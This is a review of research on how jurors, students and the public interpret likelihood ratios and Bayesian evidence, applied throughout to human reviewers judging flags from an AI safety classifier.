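Morrison and colleagues use "orthodoxy" to mean changing one's belief by the amount that Bayes' theorem requires, so that the effective likelihood ratio is close to the stated one. Nine papers tested whether readers do this. With one possible exception, the average effective ratio was always too weak, usually by a lot. When the stated ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10.

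People also treated more modest ratios as smaller than stated. Nance and Morris (2002) gave participants a ratio of 25, and the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9 in the groups that saw only the number. In a 2021 experiment by Bali and colleagues, participants received evidence with a nominal ratio of 100, expressed as a likelihood ratio, as the chance of a random match, or in words. The median effective ratio was below 10 for each format, although individuals varied widely. Neither an explanation nor a conversion chart has clearly brought people closer to the stated value.

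The possible exception is a 2016 paper by Bayer and colleagues. When participants also saw a scale of verbal labels, the median effective ratio had the same order of magnitude as the stated ratio. But participants gave their first belief on an eight-level scale and their second on a five-level scale with different wording. Morrison and colleagues write that they do not understand how anyone could calculate effective ratios from these answers.

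The flag in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 90. A reviewer with an effective ratio of 5 would put the probability of harm at 21% instead of 83% in the stream where 1 conversation in 20 is harmful, and at 0.5% instead of 8% in the stream where 1 in 1,000 is. A reviewer who also overestimates the base rate could still arrive at a reasonable answer. In the second stream, starting from odds of 1 to 50 and multiplying by 5 gives 1 to 10, which is close to the correct 1 to 11. Anyone who checked only the final probability would miss both errors.

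### Words make weak evidence backfire

Forensic experts often replace a numerical likelihood ratio with a phrase from a standard scale, on which "weak or limited support" covers ratios up to 10 and "extremely strong support" covers ratios above 1 million. Martire and colleagues compared phrases with numbers in two experiments, with 494 and 411 people. Participants changed their beliefs by similar amounts with either format, and by far less than Bayes' theorem requires.

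Weak evidence was the exception. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* recounts that participants who read a ratio of 4.5 became slightly more confident of guilt, while those who read "weak or limited" became less confident. The slides from NSW Public Defenders give an effective ratio of 0.75 for that phrase. The two stronger phrases, which stood for ratios in the hundreds and in the hundreds of thousands, had effective ratios of only 1.18 and 1.33.

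A second paper by Martire's group, in 2014, counted how many people showed this weak-evidence effect. Morrison and colleagues give the results:

| How participants saw the weak evidence | Share showing the effect |
|---|---|
| A phrase | 64% |
| A phrase with the full scale of phrases and numbers | 32% |
| A cross on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| A number | 13% |

Some of the 13% may have been careless rather than confused. In another experiment, described below, 3.7% of participants lowered their belief in guilt after reading evidence that the expert had called very strong or assigned a likelihood ratio of 1 million. They are unlikely to have thought that evidence was weak.

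In the second of the 2013 experiments, some participants read expert evidence that favoured the defendant, and weak evidence of innocence did not backfire. If people had simply misread the word "weak", the evidence should have backfired in both directions. Martire and colleagues think the pattern fits an explanation based on what people expect to hear. Similarly, in Barnett and colleagues' stick game, a weak stick counted against a contestant only among people who expected the strongest stick first. A juror may expect an expert who testifies against a defendant to have something substantial to offer. Whether a reviewer expects the same of an automated flag is an open question.

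The phrases also mean different things on different scales. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) notes that one scale from general statistics uses "very strong evidence" for values from 30 to 100. On the forensic scale, "very strong support" begins at 10,000. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 would be very strong evidence on the first scale and moderate support on the second. Printing the number avoids this problem and produces fewer reversals, but people shown only the number still don't give it the right weight.

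### DNA, shoeprints and the scale for answering

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested whether the kind of evidence matters as well as the number. They recruited 541 American adults online and gave them a case about a man accused of sexual assault. Someone had seen him near the scene, but he had a plausible alibi and did not fit the victim's initial description. Participants first read that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% would have convicted him. They then had to imagine that the test had incriminated him.

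The test compared DNA for some participants and shoeprints for others. The evidence was either moderate (a likelihood ratio of 100) or very strong (a ratio of 1 million). The expert expressed its strength as a likelihood ratio, a phrase, or a random match probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person or shoe would match. A random match probability of 1 in 100 is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 100 if the true source is certain to match.

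After reading the incriminating evidence, 24.1% of the DNA group and 9.9% of the shoeprint group voted to convict. The expert's figures were the same for both groups, so participants were using their own ideas about how good each technique is. When people stated odds of guilt, they gave very strong DNA evidence more weight than moderate DNA evidence in every format. They made the same distinction for shoeprints only when they read a random match probability. The shoeprint groups that read likelihood ratios did not respond reliably to a ten-thousandfold difference in strength.

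Thompson and Newman also varied how people answered. Some typed in odds, and their median effective ratio was 1.5. Others ticked one of 17 levels from "impossible" to "certain", and most steps changed the odds about tenfold. This group moved one or two steps on average, as if the evidence had a ratio between 10 and 100. The same evidence therefore seemed to have several to many times more effect when people ticked a level than when they typed in odds.

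Thompson and Newman suspect that typing odds understates what people believe, because most participants entered only one or two digits. Morrison and colleagues worry about the opposite error. People may choose a box by its position on the list without taking in the number beside it, so a list with different numbers would produce different measured beliefs. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody has settled the matter. Effective likelihood ratios are therefore more reliable for comparing groups that used the same response format than for measuring exactly how much weight anyone gave the evidence.

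### When it is reasonable to discount the number

A person who gives a DNA match less weight than the expert's figure of 1 million may be reasoning well, because that figure covers only the chance of a coincidental match, not laboratory error. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) describes the case of Adam Scott, whom British authorities charged with a rape in Manchester in 2011 because his DNA matched a sample from the victim. His phone records placed him in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometres away. He spent five months in custody before an investigation found that the laboratory had contaminated the sample with his DNA.

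Thompson and Newman worked out how much weight such doubts would justify. They asked each participant to estimate three chances that an innocent man would be incriminated: *R*, a coincidental match; *E*, a laboratory error; and *F*, someone planting the evidence. They assumed that a guilty man would certainly match, which gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [F + R(1 − F) + E(1 − R)(1 − F)]

The bracket adds up the ways a laboratory could report a match for an innocent man. Someone may have framed him. If not, he may match by coincidence, and if he does not match, the laboratory may wrongly report that he does.

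Suppose a juror thinks that laboratories make this error 1 time in 100 and that framing happens 1 time in 1,000. If the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in 1 million, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 91. If the chance is 1 in 100, the ratio is about 48. The expert's two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, but the juror should treat the first match as only about twice as strong as the second. Jurors who respond in much the same way to very large ratios of different sizes could be reasoning like this, even though they seem to misunderstand the ratios.

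This does not explain everything that Thompson and Newman found. Among participants who typed odds, the median likelihood ratio implied by their own estimates of error was about 98, but the median ratio they used was 1.5. Participants who ticked a level did better, changing their beliefs about as much as their own estimates justified for DNA, but too little for shoeprints. Thompson and Newman suggest that people also judge a technique's general credibility, and that years of television drama have given DNA an advantage. In a later experiment, Thompson, Grady and Morrison found that people who thought better of the expert's testimony gave the ratio more weight (*Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, 2025).

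Reviewers of AI flags have less reason to make this discount. A likelihood ratio measured on labelled test data already includes the classifier's mistakes, because the false-positive rate counts every harmless case the classifier flagged, whatever the cause. A reviewer who lowers the ratio because "the classifier makes mistakes" counts those mistakes twice. A better reason to lower it is doubt that the test cases resemble the live ones, since a change in traffic can reduce the ratio greatly.

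In seven of the jury papers, experimenters stated a ratio for whether a trace came from the defendant and then asked whether the defendant was guilty. This conflates two questions, because a juror can accept that a shoe made a print and still think its owner had an innocent reason to be there. Experimenters would create the same confusion if they gave reviewers a ratio for policy violations and then asked about "harm".

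### Agreeing with a false sentence is not the same as believing it

Morrison and colleagues' third indicator is coherence, which means avoiding logical errors such as the weak-evidence effect and the prosecutor's fallacy. Estimates of how common the prosecutor's fallacy is depend heavily on how researchers look for it.

One method is to ask people whether a sentence correctly interprets the expert. Thompson and Newman used two sentences that commit essentially the prosecutor's fallacy. The first stated that the trace was 100 (or 1 million) times more likely to have come from the defendant than from a random person. Of the people who had read a likelihood ratio, 91% accepted this sentence, compared with 57% of those who read a random match probability and 18% of those who read a phrase. The second stated that there was only 1 chance in 100 (or 1 million) that the trace came from anyone else.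 People who had read a random match probability were the most likely to accept this sentence, at 75%.

Each group preferred the false sentence that sounded most like what the expert had said. Participants may have recognised the words and agreed without noticing that the meaning had changed. Bali and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the task affects the answers. In that experiment, 84% of people who had read a phrase failed to reject a fallacious sentence, while only 26% of the equivalent group in Thompson and Newman's experiment accepted either of the two fallacious sentences.

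Researchers can instead ask for a probability and see whether it equals the one the fallacy would produce. With Nance and Morris's ratio of 25, someone who commits the fallacy would answer 25 to 1, or 96%. Only 8% of the people who read the ratio gave that answer, as did 2% of those who read the equivalent random match probability, which Nance and Morris had worded to discourage the mistake. In Thompson, Grady and Morrison's experiment, 17% of the people who received no explanation gave the fallacious answer. These rates are well below 91%, and Morrison and colleagues suggest that the fallacy may be less common than many experts fear.

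Some researchers have also marked sound reasoning as fallacious. Van Straalen and colleagues asked people whether there was "more than a 50% chance" that a fingermark belonged to the suspect, and treated agreement as the prosecutor's fallacy because the expert had not given that probability. About 40% agreed when the likelihood ratio was 5 million, and about 10% when it was 50. But with a ratio of 5 million, anyone whose prior odds are better than 1 to 5 million should agree.

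Agreement with a false sentence is still some evidence of misunderstanding. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people who accepted at least one of the two prosecution-style sentences, but not the sentence dismissing the match as nearly worthless, convicted 32% of the time. Those who accepted only the dismissive sentence convicted 3% of the time. The sentences may have captured a real misunderstanding that affected the verdict, or people already convinced of guilt may have been more willing to accept a sentence that pointed that way. More than a quarter of participants accepted both kinds of sentence, although one kind makes the match nearly conclusive and the other makes it nearly worthless, which looks more like careless agreement than a considered view.

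The participants did not know they were confused. On average, they rated their understanding of the forensic evidence 6 out of 7.

### Students who had to calculate the answer

In the jury experiments, participants supply their own prior odds. Schulz and colleagues instead gave 329 German students every number they needed. About half were fifth-year medical students and the rest studied psychology. Each student worked through the same problem in two formats, in random order, to find how many people with a positive test were infected.

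The problem was the virus test described earlier, with 10 infected people in 1,000. The likelihood-ratio version stated that a positive result increased the chance of infection eightfold, so the answer was 80 to 990. The natural-frequency version stated that the test was positive for 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others, so the answer was 8 out of 103. The students then had to work out what a second positive test would mean.

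| Share of students with the right answer | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| After two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

The order reversed because the second test takes much more work in natural frequencies. A student has to turn "8 out of 10" into 80% and "95 out of 990" into 9.6%, then apply those percentages to the 8 infected and 95 uninfected people who tested positive the first time. That leaves about 6 infected people and 9 others, or 6 out of 15. With a likelihood ratio, the student multiplies by 8 again and gets 640 to 990. Among students who got the first answer right, 41% of those using the ratio also got the second right, compared with 10% of those using natural frequencies.

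Success rates were low with both formats, and the result for natural frequencies was not unusual. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 76% of participants, including medical professionals, failed to calculate the predictive value even with natural frequencies, which had improved success rates. Schulz and colleagues did not ask their students to convert odds into a probability. Earlier experiments with likelihood ratios sometimes found success rates near 10% when people also had to do this conversion, and about 20% when they did not.

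The most common mistake with natural frequencies would do more damage than the most common mistake with the likelihood ratio. With natural frequencies, the most common mistake after one test was to give the test's true-positive rate, 8 out of 10, as the answer. This is base-rate neglect, and the answer is ten times too high, since the correct figure is about 8%. With the likelihood ratio, 43 students made the most common mistake, which was to get only the second number wrong, as in the earlier example of 80 to 920 instead of 80 to 990. That error raises the probability only from 7.5% to 8.0%.

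Counting all 43 as right would raise the success rate for likelihood ratios to about 35%, almost the same as for natural frequencies. This is an upper limit, because some of them may have written a second number that was much further off. The slip causes a larger error as the odds rise. After a second positive test, a student who keeps the total at 1,000 would write 640 to 360, which gives a 64% probability of infection instead of the correct 39%.

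Another 15 students answered "8 out of 100", apparently multiplying the 1% base rate by 8. The wording of the problem encouraged this shortcut, which is nearly right when the condition is rare and the ratio is small. It is not exact because multiplying the odds by eight does not quite multiply the chance by eight. With a base rate of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 90, a reviewer using the same shortcut would get an impossible 450%.

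Students found the likelihood ratio harder to understand than natural frequencies. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median rating for ease was −15 for the ratio and 19 for natural frequencies. They also thought the same test was more accurate when they saw the ratio, with a median of 8 on the same kind of scale, against −12 for natural frequencies. Perhaps "eightfold" sounds impressive, while 95 false alarms are hard to overlook. Reviewers who saw only the ratio might therefore overestimate the classifier's accuracy, even if they gave each flag too little weight.

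The 90 students who remembered working on similar tasks did especially well with natural frequencies, but worse with likelihood ratios than students who had never seen such a task. In the experienced group, the advantage of likelihood ratios for two tests disappeared. Schulz and colleagues suggest that learning one method can make people less flexible when a problem calls for another. That would matter if reviewers were taught natural frequencies first, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small and the students' experience was self-reported and not randomly assigned.

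### Showing past errors instead of a ratio

Ribeiro and colleagues tried replacing the likelihood ratio with a record of how often examiners are right. Their participants read about a murder case with a fingerprint on a windowsill. Some received a ratio between 5 and 550,000. Others learned how fingerprint examiners had performed in a test with 100 matching pairs of prints and 100 non-matching pairs. In the strongest version, the examiners judged 99 pairs of each kind correctly, and in the weakest only 50, no better than guessing.

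Across 738 people, belief that the print came from the defendant rose nearly four times as steeply between the weakest and strongest versions when people saw the test results as when they saw a ratio. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the test results produced better-calibrated judgements, but they acknowledge that the five strengths were not equivalent in the two formats. This mismatch is a serious problem for the comparison. Being right about 50 pairs in 100 of each kind gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and being right about 99 gives a ratio of 99. Someone who started at even odds and reasoned perfectly would move from 50% to 99% across the five sets of test results, but only from 83% to nearly 100% across the five ratios. Some of the steeper rise would therefore have appeared even if everyone had understood both formats perfectly.

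Their second experiment, with 499 people, is more informative. It paired a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million with information that examiners were right either 63% or 99% of the time. People who saw only the ratio were, on average, about 84% sure that the print was the defendant's. Those who also learned that examiners were right only 63% of the time averaged 66%. This drop is sensible, because an examiner who is wrong that often cannot provide evidence worth millions to one. People who saw the low accuracy without the ratio averaged 63%, so adding the ratio made little difference.

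That average of 63% equals the examiners' accuracy, so some participants may have copied the number, which would be the right answer only for someone who started at even odds. A test set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs can't be used to estimate how common matches are. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier is right about 99% of harmful conversations and 99% of harmless ones, a flagged conversation has only about a 9% chance of being harmful. Reviewers who copied the accuracy figure would put that chance at 99%. The natural frequencies in Schulz and colleagues' problem prevent this error because they come from a population with a realistic share of infected people.

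For a simple flag, a record of past errors and a likelihood ratio contain the same evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier test in which fingerprint examiners declared a match for 409 of 444 same-source pairs and 3 of 444 different-source pairs. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 136. A developer could show reviewers both the counts and the ratio, and the second experiment gives some evidence that people would not ignore the errors in favour of the more impressive ratio.

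The format of a conclusion may matter less when people have more to read. *Current state*, a 2026 review of DNA evidence, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which participants read an entire expert report instead of a short extract. Whether the conclusion was a likelihood ratio, a random match probability, a phrase or a flat statement made no significant difference to how they judged the evidence, but other features of the report did affect their judgments. A reviewer who reads a whole flagged conversation is in a similar position, while one who sorts a queue by flags alone is closer to the people who saw a single sentence from an expert.

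## Experiments that explain likelihood ratios before people use them

Of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, only two describe experiments in which anyone explained to participants what a likelihood ratio means. Only one of those two papers compares participants who heard the explanation with participants who did not. In that experiment, 3.0% of those who heard it changed their beliefs by the right amount, compared with 0.7% of those who did not.

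The other was a 2013 mock court exercise in which Langenburg and colleagues presented fingerprint evidence with a likelihood ratio of 250,000. They also gave the number of people expected to share the features, such as 21 in Minnesota and 28,000 in the world. Participants chose from statements such as one that the prints very likely had the same source. Those answers cannot yield an effective likelihood ratio, so the exercise cannot show whether participants gave the evidence the right weight.

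### An expert explains the ratio on video

Thompson and colleagues published the experiment with a comparison group in 2025. They recruited members of the public online and showed them a video of an expert witness testifying about a recording of a voice that might have been the suspect's. Nearly all the earlier experiments used written summaries, although jurors in common-law countries usually hear spoken evidence.

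Thompson and colleagues varied the likelihood ratio the expert gave (30 or 3,000), whether the background facts made the suspect seem more or less likely to be the speaker before the expert testified, and whether the expert explained what the ratio meant. The explanation included how to apply Bayes' theorem, using an example with a ratio of 4. In the first case, the prior odds were 1, so the posterior odds were 1 × 4, or 4 to 1.

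Participants gave their odds in up to three steps, before and after the evidence. They first said whether the speaker was more likely to be the suspect, more likely to be someone else, or equally likely to be either. Anyone who chose "equally likely" stopped there, with odds of 1. The others picked one of six bands, from "between 1 and 10 times more likely" to "more than 100,000 times", and then typed a number.

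Many participants started at odds of 1, perhaps because the first step offered that answer ready-made. From there, correct updating and the prosecutor's fallacy both lead to the stated ratio. Morrison and colleagues give the results without these ambiguous answers:

| | With explanation (232 people) | Without explanation (272 people) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their odds by the stated ratio | 7 (3.0%) | 2 (0.7%) | +2.3 points (−0.2 to +5.4) |
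| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) | −3.9 points (−10.1 to +2.5) |

The intervals come from applying Newcombe's method, a standard formula for comparing two percentages, to the counts. At the most favorable ends of these intervals, the explanation would help about 5 more people in every 100 update correctly and would more than halve the fallacy rate, from 17% to about 7%. For a company that gave 20 reviewers an equally effective explanation, the first benefit would mean one more correct answer. Thompson and colleagues found no good evidence that the explanation reduced the fallacy, but their experiment was too small to rule out a large reduction.

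Excluding people with ambiguous answers is also a problem, because it depends partly on what they answered after the explanation. If the explanation taught someone who started at even odds to multiply by 30, that success was not counted. People who started at even odds and finished anywhere else were still included, although their answers could not have been classed as either correct or fallacious. This makes all four percentages somewhat too low. Leaving out everyone who started at even odds would have avoided both problems, because people gave their starting odds before the explanation.

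One discrepancy suggests that the removed answers matter. Thompson and colleagues state that the fallacy was "not lower" among people who heard the explanation, but the counts above give 13% with the explanation and 17% without it. They may have considered a four-point gap too small to be reliable. But if their statement covers all the answers, including the ambiguous ones, then ambiguous answers must have been more common with the explanation than without it. The extra people who gave them had learned either to multiply or to repeat the ratio, and we cannot tell which.

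Exact agreement with Bayes' theorem is also a demanding test. Suppose a participant thinks someone else is seven times as likely as the suspect to be the speaker, and then hears a likelihood ratio of 30. The correct odds that the suspect is the speaker are now 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3 to 1. A participant who rounds this to 4 has an effective likelihood ratio of 28, which fails the test despite being close to 30. Rounding cannot explain the whole result, though. Participants gave a ratio of 3,000 more weight than a ratio of 30, but most gave either one less weight than the expert stated.

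### Possible reasons for the weak result

Morrison and colleagues, who include all three people who ran the experiment, point out two faults in the teaching example. One is that the first case started from even odds. A listener could have concluded that the answer is always the likelihood ratio itself, which is the prosecutor's fallacy, and the example would have seemed to confirm it. If the first case had used prior odds of 1 to 10, the posterior odds would have been 4 to 10, and the listener would have seen that the answer differs from the ratio.

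The fallacy was slightly less common among people who heard the example, and the interval's upper limit is an increase of 2.5 points. The example therefore probably did not create many new errors among the people counted, though a better one might have corrected existing errors.

The second fault is that the expert taught with a ratio of 4 and then testified to a ratio of 30 or 3,000. Morrison and colleagues recommend explaining the number the juror will actually use, because a juror has to understand one ratio in one case and does not need a general method. Reviewers of AI flags do need a general method, because the ratio can vary with the traffic. It ranged from 6 to 131 for one Google DeepMind probe, so a reviewer who could follow only the training example would be unable to interpret the other ratios. The switch from 4 to 30 may have been unfair to jurors, but it is a reasonable test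 for reviewers.

Participants may also have distrusted the expert. Those who rated the expert as more credible, or the methods as more valid, tended to give the ratio more weight. They may have been less inclined to trust voice comparison than other forensic methods. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) surveyed 897 mock jurors for *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* and found that the odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice evidence. A participant who understood the explanation but did not trust voice analysis would have counted as a failure. However, the correlation between the ratings and the weight given to the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who found the evidence convincing for other reasons may have rated the expert more highly as a result.

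Participants with higher prior odds tended to have lower effective likelihood ratios. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people may avoid extremely high final odds. Someone who starts at 10 to 1 and hears a ratio of 3,000 should finish at 30,000 to 1, and it is reasonable to hesitate to be that sure. But some of this pattern would appear even without such reluctance, because anyone who carelessly types a prior that is too high gets a lower effective ratio. Reviewers would seldom face such extreme odds. In the running example, the correct final odds are only about 1 to 11.

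Online participants may also have paid too little attention. A few became less confident that the speaker was the suspect after hearing evidence that he was, perhaps out of carelessness. But inattention would have to be extremely common to hide a large benefit. Even if half of the people in each group had ignored the video and never given the right answer, the explanation would have helped about 4.6% of those who were listening, and at most about 11%.

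People who pay attention can still accept a bad explanation of statistical evidence. In *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007), Kaye, Hans and colleagues showed a 70-minute film of a robbery trial to 480 people who had reported for jury duty at a Delaware courthouse, then had them deliberate in groups of eight. The prosecution's DNA expert testified that 1 in 5,072 white men would match hairs from the robber's sweatshirt. The defence's expert put the figure at 10 in 5,072, which left about 57 possible sources in the area, and the defence lawyer argued that the match was therefore worthless. Many jurors were inclined to agree, although even the defence's figure amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 500. A smaller number committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which the film was designed not to suggest. The jurors had received no lesson in likelihood ratios, so the experiment cannot show how well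 such a lesson would work with an attentive audience.

### Charts that do the multiplication

In 2002, Nance and Morris tested a chart that let jurors use a likelihood ratio of 25 without multiplying odds. Jurors could look up the probability they had started with and read off the probability they should finish with. According to Morrison and colleagues, the median effective ratio was between 4.1 and 5.4 with the chart, and between 4.5 and 9.0 with the ratio alone. With the chart, 9% of people gave the answer that the prosecutor's fallacy would produce, compared with 8% without it.

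*Presenting Forensic Data*, a set of slides by Nance, Ferguson and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, makes the chart look more useful. Jurors who were not needed at a county court read about a rape case in which the victim had identified the defendant and his mother had given him an alibi. Without forensic evidence, their average estimate of the probability of guilt was 36%. The average was 48% when the expert gave the chances of a coincidental match and a laboratory error, and 64% when the expert added the likelihood ratio and the chart. Because the ratio and the chart were added together, this comparison cannot separate their effects. Jurors who heard only that the samples matched, with no statistics, averaged 60%, which was not significantly different from 64%.

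The slides also report a check on whether distrust of the match could explain the result. Nance and colleagues asked a separate group to estimate the chance of a false match from any cause, then calculated how far jurors should have moved if they shared those doubts. This lowered the likelihood ratio from 25 to 17.5 and made the right probability of guilt 88%. Moving from 36% to 64% corresponds to a ratio of only about 3, so people with the chart gave the evidence too little weight even after a generous allowance for laboratory mistakes. However, the calculation compares averages from different groups of people.

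The chart's layout may have contributed to the problem. The first two columns below come from the slides, with the percentages rounded, and the last two give the same rows as odds.

| Starting probability | Final probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 1 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 75% | 99% | 3 to 1 | 75 to 1 |
| 95% | 99.8% | 19 to 1 | 475 to 1 |

The same evidence multiplies the odds by 25 in every row, but it raises the probability by 46 percentage points in the first row, 24 in the second and 5 in the third, with no visible rule. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend that charts use odds. The first row starts from even odds, which is also a flaw in the later teaching example.

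A chart of this kind would be especially poor for reviewing AI flags. Morrison and colleagues describe charts that listed prior probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. The running example's base rate of 1 in 1,000 falls between the first two rows, and with its likelihood ratio of 90, the answer would jump from 0% in the first row to 83% in the second.

A larger ratio did not make the chart more effective. *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (Nance and Morris, 2005) used DNA evidence with a random match probability of 1 in 40,000, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 40,000. Morrison and colleagues report a median effective ratio of 7.0 both with and without the chart. Nance and Morris conclude that some ways of presenting and explaining the match probability reduced undervaluation without encouraging fallacies. These findings are compatible because Nance and Morris compared several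 ways of presenting the evidence, while the figure of 7.0 isolates the effect of adding the chart to the ratio. A median can also stay the same when some people's answers change.

Another finding is that giving people more numbers can mislead them. Some jurors also learned that the laboratory wrongly reported a match 1 time in 1,000. Combining this with the chance of a coincidental match reduces the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to about 980, so the jurors should have become less sure of guilt, but where the error rate had any effect, it made them more sure.

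In 2016, Bayer and colleagues used a graph instead of a chart. It showed how the probability that a suspect was the source of a trace depends on the number of people who could have left it. This is an appealing way to state prior odds because a reader can start from "about a thousand possible offenders" instead of a probability. But participants saw the graph only together with a scale of verbal labels, and the labels alone had already brought the median effective ratio to the right order of magnitude. The published results are too coarse to show whether the graph added anything.

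Kaye and colleagues summarise a 2003 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which participants who received frequencies and the expected numbers of true and false matches were more likely to give correct posterior probabilities than those who received probabilities. These counts are natural frequencies, so they already include the base rate, whereas a chart for a likelihood ratio requires readers to supply a starting probability.

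### Calculating the answer and believing it

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* labels the prior odds in Bayes' theorem as the decision-maker's and the likelihood ratio as the expert's. A juror who uses the theorem must therefore multiply correctly and also accept the expert's ratio as a fair measure of the evidence. Explaining the theorem teaches jurors the multiplication but gives them no reason to accept the ratio, and some specialists think they should be wary of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has publicised a warning from two of its own experts that the likelihood ratio method can let personal preference influence testimony.

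A low effective likelihood ratio does not show which of the two went wrong. Results from Schulz and colleagues suggest that the distinction matters. Without a lesson, 21.6% of their students found the exact posterior odds from a base rate and a likelihood ratio, compared with under 1% of the people in the voice experiment who were given no explanation. The students were better educated and had simpler numbers, but they were also told to calculate and had no expert to doubt. Some people in the voice experiment may have been able to do the calculation but not realised that they were expected to.

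Morrison and colleagues propose a double question to separate the two. After the evidence, the experimenter asks what odds the participant actually assigns, and then what the odds would be if the participant applied Bayes' theorem to the stated ratio. Suppose a reviewer starts from odds of 1 to 19 and sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90:

| Reviewer's own odds | Odds by Bayes' theorem, according to the reviewer | Likely explanation |
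|---|---|---|
| 90 to 19 | 90 to 19 | Can calculate and accepts the ratio |
| 10 to 19 | 90 to 19 | Can calculate but treats the ratio as if it were 10 |
| 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | Prosecutor's fallacy |
| 10 to 19 | 10 to 19 | Probably cannot calculate |

If reviewers answered only the first question, those in the second and fourth rows would look identical, even though one needs a lesson in arithmetic and the other needs either evidence about the classifier or no correction.

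The question about belief should come before the calculation, because otherwise some people would copy the calculated result as their own belief. In an experiment with an untrained comparison group, asking people to "apply Bayes' theorem" would test vocabulary as well as understanding, since the phrase means nothing to someone who has never heard of it. A plainer version might ask what the odds would be for a person who started from the same odds and trusted the stated ratio completely.

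Explaining where a likelihood ratio came from may help more when people can do the calculation but do not accept the ratio. *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, a 2026 workshop paper by Keppens, presents a system that does this with a language model. A separate program first calculates the ratio from a network of linked probabilities, such as the chance that a suspect touched a victim and the chance that a trace then transferred. GPT-5.4 then explains the results in prose and can answer questions about them. Keppens gives the model the calculations because language models can write fluent explanations that contain wrong numbers. The study examines the quality of the explanations in selected cases, but not whether they change how readers use the ratio.

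Greater acceptance of a stated likelihood ratio is not always an improvement. A reviewer may have good reason to discount a ratio measured on a different kind of traffic, but in an experiment that measured only agreement with the stated ratio, doing so would count as an error.

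## Controlled trials of short courses in Bayesian reasoning

The brief explanations in the jury experiments changed little. Education researchers have had much better results with longer lessons, from about half an hour to two hours, in which people learn a method for working out a positive predictive value and then practise it. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, gave law and medical students computer courses that took 32 minutes on average. Students who took the best course got an estimated 15% of answers right beforehand, 72% straight afterwards and 57% about eight weeks later.

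These figures are not directly comparable with those for jurors, because the jurors had to state their beliefs, while the students only had to calculate. Students received a base rate, a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, and combined them into a probability. This is the same inference as multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio, but the courses did not teach likelihood ratios.

### Counting cases or learning the formula

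*Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) compared two kinds of computer tutorial. One taught people to turn probabilities into frequencies, so that a 90% true-positive rate becomes "90 of the 100 harmful conversations". The other taught them to insert the probabilities into Bayes' theorem. The frequency tutorial produced a larger immediate improvement, which also lasted longer. The two tutorials did equally well on new kinds of problem, so people who learned the formula could also use it beyond the examples they had practised.

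Ruscio (2003), in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, also found that Bayes' theorem was harder to retain. He taught 113 students using one of four methods: Bayes' theorem, two-by-two tables, grids of symbols, or tree diagrams filled with counts. Each group read instructions, watched a demonstration based on a mammogram problem, and asked questions. The four groups did equally well on new problems right after the lesson. Four weeks later, the students taught Bayes' theorem solved fewer problems than the others and understood the reasoning less well.

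The students' results at the end of the lesson gave no reason to prefer any of the methods. The groups were small, with about 28 students in each. Because every group received a lesson, the experiment shows which methods' effects lasted better but not how much of the benefit over no teaching remained.

### Why counting may help

Some psychologists think that frequencies help because human minds evolved to track how often things happen. Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau (2015), in *How to train your Bayesian*, tested a different explanation, that people learn to see one group as part of another and that frequencies are just one way of showing them this.

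In the running example, the answer is the number of harmful flagged conversations divided by the number of all flagged conversations. Someone who understands this can get the answer from percentages. Of all conversations, 0.09% are harmful and flagged, and 0.999% are harmless and flagged. Dividing 0.09 by their sum, 1.089, gives 8%, as before.

Sirota and colleagues created two kinds of training, using problems that contained no frequencies and hid how the groups were related. Both taught people to identify which groups were part of larger ones, but only one also taught them to convert the numbers into frequencies. People improved about equally with either training, immediately and a week later.

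The evidence for "no difference" was a Bayes factor of 5. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for comparing two hypotheses, so the results were five times as probable if the two kinds of training were equally good as if they were not. Someone who started with even odds should now be about 83% sure that they were equally good. That leaves considerable doubt, and a week may have been too short for a difference to appear. Ruscio's groups also did equally well at first and differed only when he retested them after four weeks.

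If Sirota and colleagues are right, a course on likelihood ratios can use odds and percentages, as long as people learn which groups the numbers describe. For example, posterior odds of 90 to 999 mean that the flagged group contains 90 correct flags for every 999 false ones. Nobody has tested a course that teaches odds this way.

### A one-hour class, with and without counts in the question

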